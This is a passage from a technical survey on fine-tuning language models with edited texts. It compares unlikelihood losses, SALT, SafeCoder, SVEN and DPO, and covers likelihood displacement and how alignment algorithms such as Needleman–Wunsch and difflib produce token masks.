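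The gradient supports this explanation. The whole-output loss lowers each token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 one fiftieth as much as that of a token with probability 0.5. The token-level loss lowers the logit of the 0.99 token almost twice as much as that of the 0.5 token. The whole-output loss therefore works like a crude mask that selects the tokens the model is unsure of, which may not be the errors.

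Outputs in SCAN and COGS also follow fixed rules, so a trained model can give a complete output a probability close to 1, where P/(1 − P) is large. A clinical note or a program can usually take many forms, so no single version is likely to reach such a probability. Jiang and colleagues had no preferred text for the altered command, so they could not have built a mask by comparing two texts. Their result is evidence against penalising every token, but only weak evidence of how −log(1 − P) would compare with a masked penalty on edits.

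### How DPO treats shared tokens

Yao and colleagues found that SALT did better than DPO on clinicians' edits. They suggest that DPO penalises the entire rejected summary, which is unsuitable when most of its words also appear in the preferred one. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, make the same objection to DPO in general, but DPO's gradient shows that the objection is only partly right.

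The DPO loss depends on a single number, the margin, which is the expression inside the logistic function σ. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out the gradient token by token. With m for the margin, it is

−β · σ(−m) · [ Σ ∇ log p(preferred token) − Σ ∇ log p(rejected token) ]

Before the divergence point, both texts have the same tokens after the same preceding words, so these tokens' terms in the two sums are identical and cancel. DPO therefore neither rewards nor penalises these tokens. *TAB-PO* (2026) also observes this, and points out the disadvantage that DPO has no term that directly raises the probability of a correct shared token when the model gives it too low a probability.

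*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) adds a mask to DPO that removes the shared opening of two reasoning texts, so that training concentrates on the parts that differ. If the training code sums the log-probabilities, as the standard formula does, the mask changes nothing, because the terms for the shared opening already cancel. The mask matters only in variants where these terms don't cancel, such as those that divide each sum by the length of its text.

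After the two texts diverge, any word they share follows different words in each. In the aspirin pair, DPO lowers the probability of "aspirin" after "patient takes one" and raises it after "patient doesn't want to take". These are different probabilities, so their gradients cancel only to the extent that the model treats the two contexts alike.

For insertions, DPO gives a better signal than SALT at the point where the texts diverge. When the clinician changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain.", DPO lowers the probability of "chest" as the first word and raises that of "Denies", whereas SALT rewards both. When the clinician adds a dose after "Fish oil", DPO lowers the probability of the full stop that SALT rewards. DPO benefits from having no mask in these cases because the wrong token also appears later in the preferred text.

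### A pair with one changed token

Suppose a model writes "Take 20 mg daily" and an editor corrects it to "Take 10 mg daily". For each word in the rejected text, the table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the logit of that word's token. The probabilities are invented.

| Preceding words | Token | p | Unlikelihood on every token | Unlikelihood on the whole text | Masked unlikelihood | DPO |
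|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Take | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Take | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Take 20 | mg | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Take 20 mg | daily | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.60 |

Here, the first three losses act only on the rejected text, while the DPO column includes the preferred text wherever the two share a context. The DPO figures omit the common factor β · σ(−m), which is 0.05 at the start of training if β is 0.1, so only the pattern within that column is meaningful.

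The token-level penalty without a mask pushes "mg" down hardest, even though "mg" is correct. The penalty on the whole text pushes "daily" down hardest, because the model gave it the lowest probability. Only the masked penalty acts on "20" alone. DPO pushes "20" down hardest and doesn't affect "Take", but it also pushes "daily" down.

In the preferred text, DPO raises the tokens' logits instead of lowering them. Suppose "10" has a probability of 0.30 after "Take", "mg" has 0.95 after "Take 10", and "daily" has 0.60 after "Take 10 mg". DPO then raises their logits by 1.00, 0.05 and 0.40, respectively.

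If the model treated the contexts "Take 20 mg" and "Take 10 mg" as unrelated, "daily" would become less likely after the wrong dose and more likely after the right one. Real models probably treat them as very similar. In the extreme case, any change to a logit in one context also occurs in the other, so the net push on "daily" is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the word becomes less likely in both texts even though the editor didn't change it. This happens because the model already gave "daily" a higher probability after the right dose, which makes the reward there weaker than the penalty after the wrong one.

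The preferred text as a whole still becomes more probable in this example. For a small training step, and with one rival word at each later position, the log-probability of "10" rises by 1.30 units, while those of "mg" and "daily" fall by 0.005 and 0.16. But if nine words like "daily" followed the dose, their combined fall of 1.44 would outweigh the rise. The log-probability of the rejected text would fall even more, so the margin would grow and the DPO loss would decrease while both texts became less probable.

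*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a similar result in a simplified model. When the two texts differ only in their last token, DPO raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one. When they differ in one token in the middle, a DPO step will probably lower both probabilities, under an assumption about how the model's predictions in the two texts are related.

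*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a general condition. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities. A small DPO step on the pair lowers the preferred text if

g⁺ · g⁻ > g⁺ · g⁺

The left side measures how much a change that raises the probability of one text also raises that of the other, and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* finds that it grows as the texts share more similar tokens. The shared opening contributes to both gradients and cancels in the DPO update, but the update for the later tokens can still change the opening's probability because all the tokens depend on the same parameters.

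### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often makes the preferred text less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities add up to one, some other text must become more probable. The paper calls the displacement benign if that text is as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

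Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves an extreme version for a model that ignores word order and context. In that model, DPO steadily lowers an upper limit on the preferred text's probability and moves the probability to texts made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the preferred text from the rejected one. In the dose example, that would be "10 10 10 10". Real language models use context, so the proof shows more about what the DPO loss permits than about what happens in practice.

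Razin and colleagues found displacement even when each text was a single token. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens of a different meaning that rose |
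|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These tokens are all at the divergence point, where the logit calculation above predicts that the preferred token gains. That calculation leaves out how the network produces its logits. The network turns the preceding words into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h, and has a list W of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of h and its W, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

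DPO moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, which raises the logit of every token whose W points in a similar direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is (0.9, 0.2) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 0.8) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, W⁺ − W⁻ is (−0.1, 1.2), because their first numbers are similar and mostly cancel. A step in this direction raises the logit of "No" by 0.15 and the logit of "Yes" by 1.06. If the initial probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.13 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "Never", the step makes "No" less probable even though its logit rises.

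Training also changes the lists W, and this change favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement cannot occur in this single-token case if only W changes and h stays fixed. Displacement therefore depends on how the model represents the texts, and a count of shared tokens cannot fully predict it. The masked unlikelihood loss also changes h, so masking does not rule out similar side effects.

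### Does a small edit predict displacement?

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score, for "centered hidden embedding similarity". If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred text and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected text, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

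They tested the CHES score by training OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public sets of ranked answers. Ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. When they grouped pairs by edit distance, the preferred texts became more probable in almost every group.

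This result weakens Pal and colleagues' explanation for ordinary preference data, but it is weaker evidence about light corrections. The answers in ordinary preference datasets usually come from separate attempts, so even the most similar pairs are probably far less alike than a clinical note and its edit. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the studies that attribute the problem to similar pairs measure similarity in different ways.

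By the CHES formula, corrections that delete words may also carry more risk of displacement than corrections that add them. For an almost exact copy, H⁺ and H⁻ are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero. Razin and colleagues found that hidden embeddings nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so the score tends to be higher when the rejected text is longer. None of these studies has tested the prediction about deletions and additions on human edits.

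Later studies look for other causes of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that when training on one pair at a time, a single step raised the preferred text's probability as intended. When training covered many pairs, updates from one pair affected related texts in others, and the study suggests that this interference contributes to displacement. Razin and colleagues' single-prompt results show that it can't be the only cause. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected text tends to dominate the loss, so that probability moves to texts outside the training pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a large part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability fell sharply.

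### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues found that training models to prefer one refusal of an unsafe request over another made them more likely to comply. They used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the training data ranked refusals above compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on other requests.

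Displacement does not always make a model worse. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and scored their answers with a reward model. The best models were not the ones that gave the preferred texts the highest probability. Models that gave these texts a slightly lower probability produced more varied answers, which did better on new prompts, while models that gave them a higher probability recalled facts better.

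Open-ended chat has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can move to another. Mathematics problems have only a few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is harmful in that case. The same should apply to corrections of a dose or an encryption key.

### Keeping the preferred text probable

Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive. As *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model trained with the method, describes it, the loss adds a penalty whenever the preferred text becomes less probable than under the reference model. In the notation used earlier for DPO, this subtracts

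λ · max(0, log( q(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x) ))

from the difference between the two log-ratios, before β scales it. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shi and colleagues print the term with the rejected text's probability where the reference model's should be, which does not match their own description of it.

The extra term is zero while the preferred text is at least as probable as it was at the start. Once it falls below that level, its tokens count 1 + λ times in the gradient, while the rejected text's tokens still count once. The shared tokens before the divergence point then no longer cancel, and the model gets a reward of weight λ for each. The Bielik report says DPO-Positive does better than DPO, especially when the two texts differ by few edits.

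A simpler remedy is to add the ordinary loss on the preferred text to the DPO loss. Shi and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models whose developers did this. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term prevented the fall in refusals, but training only on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised refusals more. Such filtering suits data with many redundant pairs, but user edits are informative because the two texts in each pair are so similar. A filter might remove the most precise corrections.

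TAB-PO instead adds a reward for preferred tokens that the model gives too little probability, including those whose DPO terms cancel. All these changes bring DPO closer to SALT, which has always trained on the shared and added words of the preferred text.

### SALT against DPO

Yao and colleagues compared the two methods in 2023 on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, using the clinicians' edits described earlier and two values of β. METEOR is another measure of similarity to the edited note. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred text more, relative to the original model, than that of the rejected text.

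| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.203 | 0.292 |
| SALT | 0.591 | 0.394 | 0.215 | 0.320 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.484 | 0.379 | 0.210 | 0.301 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.372 | 0.191 | 0.291 |

SALT has the best score in every column. It beats DPO on reward accuracy, although DPO trains directly on that difference and SALT does not. Yao and colleagues say DPO did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the results in the table are mixed. With β = 0.1, DPO scored higher on ROUGE-2 and METEOR and slightly lower on ROUGE-1. With β = 0.5, it scored higher only on reward accuracy.

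Yao and colleagues' explanation is doubtful because shared terms cancel in DPO. In a lightly edited note, DPO doesn't penalise the words before the first edit, and it partly offsets the penalty on the shared words after it. For the insertions that Yao and colleagues print, DPO also gives the better signal at the point of the edit. Displacement could still have hurt DPO, but they don't report how the probability of the edited notes changed.

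A simpler explanation is that SALT learns from more of the data. If a clinician left a note unchanged, the DPO terms cancel and the pair produces no gradient, while SALT and ordinary fine-tuning still train on the note. Such notes may be a large share of the training data. SALT also learns to write complete notes in the clinicians' style, which raises ROUGE scores, whereas DPO learns only from the contrast between the two versions.

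Unchanged notes would also distort reward accuracy. If the two texts in a pair are identical, their rewards are equal, so the pair counts as a failure for every method. The highest possible score could then be well below 1. Yao and colleagues also write the reward formulas with plain probabilities where DPO uses logarithms. This is probably a misprint, since they cite a standard DPO library for the measure.

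The test is also limited because it used one very small model, two values of β and one small dataset, and the table has no confidence intervals. Yao and colleagues report one learning rate for all their experiments, though DPO may need a different one from ordinary fine-tuning. They chose GPT-2 because their DPO software did not yet support T5, which they used for their other results. Mishra and colleagues later used both losses on larger models, with edits by GPT-4.

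SALT and DPO differ in more than which rejected tokens they penalise. SALT also uses the ordinary loss on the preferred text, rewards shared tokens and has a different form of penalty. A fairer test would add the ordinary loss to DPO, or keep SALT's other terms fixed and change only which rejected tokens it penalises. Yao and colleagues suggest a version of DPO that uses only the differing tokens of the rejected text, but did not test it.

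## Finding the differing tokens and the errors this introduces

Every method that penalises only the differing tokens needs a program to find them. The program can use only the words of the two texts, which can often be aligned in more than one way. If it picks the wrong alignment, training lowers the probability of words that the editor wanted to keep.

### The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm

The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which Yao and colleagues used for SALT, finds the sequence alignment with the highest score under a chosen scoring rule. A simple rule adds one point for each pair of identical words and subtracts one for each pair of different words and each gap.

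Two ten-word sentences already have about eight million possible sequence alignments, so checking them all is impractical. The algorithm instead solves the problem for the shortest openings of the two texts and extends the solution word by word. Let F(i, j) be the best score for the first i words of the rejected text and the first j words of the preferred text. A sequence alignment of these words can end in only three ways: with the two last words as a pair, with the last rejected word in a gap, or with the last preferred word in a gap. The best score is therefore

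F(i, j) = max( F(i−1, j−1) + s, F(i−1, j) − 1, F(i, j−1) − 1 )

where s is 1 if the two last words are identical and −1 if they differ. Along the edges, where one text has no words yet, F(i, 0) = −i and F(0, j) = −j.

Suppose a model writes "take one aspirin daily" and an editor changes it to "take aspirin twice daily". The rejected text runs down the side of the table and the preferred text along the top:

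| | (start) | take | aspirin | twice | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | **0** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| take | −1 | **1** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| one | −2 | **0** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| aspirin | −3 | −1 | **1** | **0** | −1 |
| daily | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The bottom right cell holds the best score for the full texts, which is three matches minus two gaps. To recover the sequence alignment, the program starts there and walks back through the cells that produced each value, shown in bold. A diagonal step pairs two words, and a vertical or horizontal step leaves a gap. The path pairs "take", "aspirin" and "daily" with their copies and leaves "one" and "twice" unpaired. SALT would penalise "one" and reward everything else. A position-by-position comparison would also have marked "aspirin" as changed.

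The masks depend only on which identical tokens the program pairs. Under the scores above, the sequence alignment that Yao and colleagues print for "patient takes one aspirin daily" scores −4. Pairing both "takes" and "one" with words the editor inserted gives a better score, −3. Both alignments produce the same masks because only "patient" and "aspirin" match in each.

For other pairs, the scoring rule does change the masks. Suppose the editor moves the last word of a four-word stretch to the front and replaces the other three. Matching the two copies of the moved word takes six gaps and scores −5, while pairing the old and new words in order scores −4. The algorithm therefore chooses the in-order pairing, and SALT penalises a word that the editor kept. With a smaller gap penalty, the algorithm would match the two copies.

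### Matching program code with difflib

He and colleagues built SafeCoder's masks with difflib instead. According to the Python documentation's *difflib* entry, the library finds the longest unbroken run of identical items, keeps that match, and repeats the search on either side of it. This does not always give the fewest edits, but it tends to give matches that "look right" to people. A method that minimises edits will match isolated words wherever it can, even far from where they belong.

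When several runs are equally long, difflib takes the one that starts earliest in the first text it is given, so the result can depend on the order of the texts. The documentation's example is "tide" and "diet", which share no two consecutive letters, so every run has length one. With "tide" first, difflib picks the "t", which is the last letter of "diet", and has nothing left to match. With "diet" first, it picks the "d" and then also finds the "e". Needleman–Wunsch finds two matches in either order.

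In a sequence of 200 or more items, difflib by default also ignores any item whose repeats make up over 1% of the total, unless it is next to another match. In a function of 300 tokens, a token that occurs five times exceeds this limit, so commas, brackets and line breaks usually will. An unchanged bracket between two edited expressions can then count as a differing token, and the unlikelihood loss will penalise it. Developers can turn this rule off with a single setting.

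He and colleagues also kept their pairs simpler by discarding code changes that touched more than 40 lines or more than two files, because large changes usually do more than fix a vulnerability. This limit should make the matching easier too.

### SVEN's choice between characters and lines

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced an earlier system, SVEN, and tested how finely to compare two programs. SVEN leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains two short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, that are placed before the input. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards unsafe code. On changed tokens, SVEN trains the two prefixes to produce different predictions. On unchanged tokens, another loss keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

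One of their 803 training pairs fixes a web page that displayed users' text without removing malicious scripts. The unsafe line is `content = await self.content`, and the safe one is `content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`. He and Vechev considered three levels of comparison:

| Level | Marked in the unsafe program | Marked in the safe program |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | everything | everything |
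| Line | the whole line | the whole line |
| Character | nothing | `markupsafe.escape(` and `)` |

Character-level masks are the most precise, but they mark nothing in the unsafe program when a fix only adds code. He and Vechev thought this would give SVEN too little to learn from unsafe code, so they used character-level masks for the safe program and line-level masks for the unsafe one. In the example, the unsafe program's line-level mask covers "await", where the model should have written "markupsafe". It also covers "content =", which is correct in both programs.

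He and Vechev compared the options on CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. Whole-program masks gave the weakest control over security and mixed masks the strongest. With the mixed masks, SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. This supports the idea that the unsafe text needs some marked tokens even when the fix only adds code, and that wrongly marking a few neighbours is acceptable. The result may not carry over to unlikelihood training, because SVEN uses a different loss, which lowers an unsafe token's probability under the secure prefix relative to its probability under the unsafe prefix.

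A year later, SafeCoder went back to precise differences for both programs. If a fix only adds code, the rejected program may have no differing tokens for the unlikelihood loss to penalize. Such fixes are common in security work, where the typical fault is a missing check. In one of He and Vechev's tests, CodeGen often checked that an index was below the upper limit of a list but not that it was at least zero.

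### How a matching goes wrong

Needleman–Wunsch and difflib both keep words in order, so neither can match both phrases when an edit swaps them. Suppose the model writes "aspirin daily, no chest pain" and the editor changes it to "no chest pain, aspirin daily". Both match "no chest pain" and mark "aspirin", "daily" and the comma as differing tokens. Penalizing "aspirin" as the first word makes some sense, since the editor wanted another opening, but penalizing "daily" after "aspirin" makes no sense, because the preferred text also contains "aspirin daily".

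Paraphrases cause wrong penalties even with the best possible matching. If an editor changes "Patient has high blood pressure and diabetes" to "Patient has hypertension and asthma", the differing tokens of the rejected text are "high", "blood", "pressure" and "diabetes". Only "diabetes" is false, but training also penalizes the other three because the editor preferred a technical term.

Alignment can match a repeated word to the wrong copy. Suppose a model writes "Patient has no pain" about a patient who is in pain, and an editor corrects this to "Patient has pain, no fever". The highest-scoring sequence alignment, with a score of 0, matches the model's mistaken "no" to the "no" before "fever" and marks "pain" as the differing token. The correct alignment, in which the editor deleted "no" and kept "pain", scores −1. SALT would then reward the model for writing "no" after "Patient has" and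 penalise "pain", although the patient is in pain. difflib makes the same wrong match.

Some pairs have several equally good matchings. When an editor shortens "pain in left knee and left hip" to "pain in left hip", the deleted words could be "knee and left" or "left knee and". Both matchings have four matches and three gaps. In the second, the program marks the first "left", which comes before the divergence point. The loss then penalises "left" after "pain in", while training on the preferred text rewards the same word in the same context. With equal weights, the two terms pull the probability of "left" towards one half.

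A program that walks back from the end of the Needleman–Wunsch table and takes a match whenever it can will make this bad choice. difflib makes the good choice here because "pain in left" is the longest matching run. But if both texts continued with "since Monday", the longest run would be "left hip since Monday", and difflib would mark the first "left" too. A program can avoid this by matching the texts' common opening before comparing the rest. Under the scoring rule above, this never lowers the best score.

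The way a tokenizer splits words can also cause errors. In the aspirin example from SALT, the loss penalises "takes" after "patient", as intended, if the tokenizer keeps "takes" whole. If it splits the word into "take" and "s", difflib matches "take" to the "take" in "doesn't want to take". SALT then rewards "take" right after "patient", where the editor wanted "doesn't", and penalises only the "s". Under the simple scoring rule, Needleman–Wunsch gives the same score to the alignments with and without the "take" match, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

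Numbers are another example, because some tokenizers split them into digits. When 1024 becomes 2048, both programs match the 0 and the 4. SALT would penalise the 1 and the 2 but reward the 4 that completes the wrong number. SafeCoder doesn't reward shared tokens, so it only leaves the 0 and the 4 unpenalised.

Such an accident occasionally helps. Many tokenizers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. In the web page example, "await" follows a space in the unsafe line and a bracket in the safe line, so a comparison of tokens would correctly mark the unsafe "await" after all.

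### Why a wrong mark does so much damage

A program may find two ways of matching the texts almost equally good, but a mask of zeros and ones doesn't record how close they were, so a wrongly marked token gets the same penalty as a real error.

A harmless differing word often gets a larger penalty than the actual error, because the penalty is strongest on words the model is confident about. In the paraphrase example, the model might give "pressure" a probability of 0.95 after "high blood", and "diabetes" a probability of 0.30. The unlikelihood loss is then 3.00 for "pressure" and 0.36 for "diabetes", so training penalizes the harmless word more and teaches the model not to finish a common phrase.

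SALT is especially sensitive to wrongly marking a shared token as differing, because it rewards shared tokens. With equal weights, the mistake replaces an upward push of 1 − p on the token's logit with a downward push of p, where p is the token's probability. This is a change of 1 whatever the value of p. SafeCoder's loss has no term for shared tokens, so the same mistake only adds a downward push of p.

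A loss on the whole text, such as DPO, doesn't match tokens between the two texts, so matching errors can't harm it. However, DPO also lowers the probability of "high blood pressure" in the rejected text.

### Correct matchings that miss the fault

The differing tokens show what an editor changed, which is not always what was wrong. This is clearest when the rejected text omits something. If an editor changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain." or adds a dose to "Fish oil.", every token of the rejected text has a match in the edited text, so the penalty applies to none of them, even though the original "chest pain" note states the opposite of the truth. In another example from Yao and colleagues, the model wrote "chest pain" for a patient who did have it, and the editor changed it to "Confirms chest pain." The words "chest pain" are treated the same way for both patients, although they were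 wrong for the first and only incomplete for the second.

A simple remedy would be to mark the rejected text's token at the divergence point even if it has a match later. This would penalise "chest" as the first word of the note and the full stop after "Fish oil". It would also correct the "no pain" example. DPO already lowers the probability of these tokens without a special rule. However, the remedy would also penalise some acceptable openings that the editor changed only for style.

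Mishra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn human-written discharge instructions into rejected texts by adding unimportant material or leaving out important material. A doctor and two medical students checked ten samples and judged 72% of the omissions harmful, compared with 35% of the additions. About two thirds of the harmful edits were omissions. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that omissions made up about 85% of the harmful edits by ChatGPT.

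One printed example lists symptoms for which a patient should seek immediate help. GPT-4 removed "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" and added three medical terms, including "blood loss anemia". The doctor judged both omissions harmful and all three additions harmless. SALT would penalise the additions, but it has no token to penalise for the missing symptoms. It would also reward "lightheadedness" directly after "chest pain", where the model should have listed the missing symptoms.

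When GPT-4 instead corrected a smaller model's summaries, the differing tokens of the rejected text were mostly words that GPT-4 deleted. The annotators thought only 12% of these deletions made a summary more accurate. In one case, GPT-4 deleted advice to keep creams and lotions off a surgical wound. Penalizing those words would train the model to stop giving sound advice.

Changes to program code raise a similar problem. One public collection of security fixes contains a change that only renamed a directory. It was included because its description contained the words "path" and "fix". He and Vechev checked their pairs by hand to remove such cases. When they instead trained SVEN on all the unchecked pairs, about 19 times as many, the model wrote code that was less secure and worked less often. More accurate matching would not have helped, because the differences themselves were irrelevant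 to security.

### SALT and DPO on edits by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Mishra and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 make both kinds of edits, so light and heavy edits can be compared. They measured the overlap between the two texts of a pair with ROUGE-1, shown here on a scale of 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of edits that annotators judged to have followed the prompt.

| Task | Editor | Overlap | Edits that worked |
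|---|---|---|---|
| Add errors to a human summary | GPT-4 | 0.86 | 54% |
| Add errors to a human summary | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 33% |
| Correct a model's summary | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 43% |
| Correct a model's summary | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 29% |

They then trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 7B on up to 5,000 hospital notes and tested them on 128 others. The next table gives the DPO score first and the SALT score second. "Medical terms" measures how well the medical terms in a summary agree with those in the reference. "Factuality" is a rating by GPT-4 from 1 to 10. For the last column, medical students compared 50 summaries with those from ordinary fine-tuning and chose the more accurate of each pair.

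| Model and task | Editor | ROUGE-L | Medical terms | Factuality | Wins over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, added errors | GPT-4 | 37.35 / 38.55 | 34.76 / 36.47 | 4.42 / 4.60 | 78% / 72% |
| GPT-2, added errors | GPT-3.5 | 34.70 / 34.34 | 32.82 / 32.03 | 4.24 / 4.04 | 62% / 44% |
| GPT-2, corrections | GPT-4 | 34.30 / 36.95 | 33.64 / 34.35 | 4.34 / 4.48 | 72% / 74% |
| GPT-2, corrections | GPT-3.5 | 34.34 / 34.55 | 32.94 / 33.33 | 4.44 / 4.12 | 66% / 53% |
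| Llama-2, added errors | GPT-4 | 40.47 / 40.50 | 36.82 / 37.51 | 6.71 / 6.82 | 60% / 74% |
| Llama-2, added errors | GPT-3.5 | 38.15 / 38.32 | 36.30 / 36.85 | 6.61 / 6.54 | 60% / 56% |
| Llama-2, corrections | GPT-4 | 34.92 / 34.70 | 32.95 / 32.04 | – | – |
| Llama-2, corrections | GPT-3.5 | 36.48 / 34.87 | 34.51 / 32.84 | – | – |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 34.51 on ROUGE-L, 31.83 on medical terms and 3.96 on factuality with GPT-2, and 38.03, 35.47 and 6.48 with Llama-2.

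With GPT-4's edits, SALT beat DPO on every automatic score except in the Llama-2 run on corrections, where both methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.03 points of ROUGE-L for Llama-2. The students' choices were less one-sided, and with 50 summaries, a gap like 78% to 72% could easily be due to chance.

With GPT-3.5's edits, SALT did worse than DPO on factuality and in the students' preferences wherever Mishra and colleagues measured them. It did better than DPO on ROUGE-L and medical terms in two of the four runs. The worst case was GPT-2 trained on added errors, where the students preferred SALT's summaries to those from ordinary fine-tuning only 44% of the time.

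Mishra and colleagues blame the sequence alignment. GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences, which they think made the alignment less accurate and added noise to SALT's training. This is plausible because paraphrases and moved phrases easily cause alignment errors. But Mishra and colleagues did not check any masks by hand or try another alignment program on the same pairs, so they did not measure the noise directly.

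Their results suggest that the matching is at most part of the explanation. DPO uses no matching, yet it also did better with GPT-4's added errors than with GPT-3.5's. For Llama-2, the difference in ROUGE-L was 2.32 points for DPO and 2.18 for SALT. Whatever helped DPO there probably helped SALT too. For GPT-2, the difference was 2.65 points for DPO and 4.21 for SALT, so matching errors may explain more of SALT's difference. The Llama-2 runs on corrections do not fit the explanation. GPT-4's corrections had the higher overlap, but SALT scored slightly lower with them than with GPT-3.5's.

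The edits also differed in quality. GPT-3.5 listed nine edits to the symptom list, and seven of them only insert "and" or some form of "please", as in "Please You will need an INR checked". The doctor found harm only in the other two, both omissions. GPT-3.5 also dropped the last item of the instructions without listing the change. SALT would penalise "and" and "Please" here even if the tokens were matched perfectly. The quality ratings are rough, since they come from ten samples and the annotators barely agreed on which of GPT-4's inserted errors were harmful (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

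Low overlap can also hurt SALT even when every match is correct, because more tokens count as differing and most of them are harmless rewording. Separating this effect from that of incorrect matches would require keeping the pairs fixed and changing only the masks, for example by correcting a sample of the masks by hand.

### Recording the edits

Yao and colleagues warned in 2023 that when a text has many complex edits, the sequence alignment may select the wrong negative candidates, so that training rewards or penalises the wrong tokens. They filtered their own data to limit this, partly by ignoring isolated differing tokens, but expected data in real use to be messier. They had tried only one matching algorithm, and they suggested restricting the comparison to medical terms so that differences in ordinary wording would not count.

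Yao and colleagues also propose recording each change as the user makes it. The masks would then come from the editing software, and the rest of the training would stay the same. They note that this would take a lot of extra engineering work.

A log would show which "left" the editor deleted and which "no" was the mistake, and it could show that a phrase moved if the editor cut and pasted it. It would not help with paraphrases or with omissions, where the editor deletes nothing. It can also mark too many words as changed. If a clinician deletes a sentence and retypes it with one word changed, the log records every word as replaced.

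When a language model makes the edits, its own list of changes could serve as the log. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote such a list before each edited summary. However, Mishra and colleagues (2023) found that about 14% of ChatGPT's edits were missing from its lists.

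## Where the probability goes when a token is penalised

Even a perfect mask only determines which tokens training should push down. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so other tokens gain whatever the penalised token loses. An editor who replaces "takes" has a particular word in mind, but a penalty on "takes" contains no information about that word.

### The gradient of each penalty

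Let z be the logits, k the penalised token and i any other token. Under the softmax function, a small rise in a logit changes the penalised token's probability at these rates:

∂pₖ/∂zₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ)  and  ∂pₖ/∂zᵢ = −pₖpᵢ

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − pₖ), changes with pₖ at the rate 1/(1 − pₖ). Multiplying the two rates gives its gradient:

pₖ for the penalised token, and −pₖpᵢ/(1 − pₖ) for every other token

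The negated likelihood, log pₖ, changes at the rate 1/pₖ, so its gradient is

1 − pₖ for the penalised token, and −pᵢ for every other token

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so both penalties lower the penalised token's logit and raise all the others. The table gives an example with a three-token vocabulary, first with the penalised token at probability 0.6 and then at 0.01. The probabilities of the other two tokens are in the ratio 3 to 1 in both cases.

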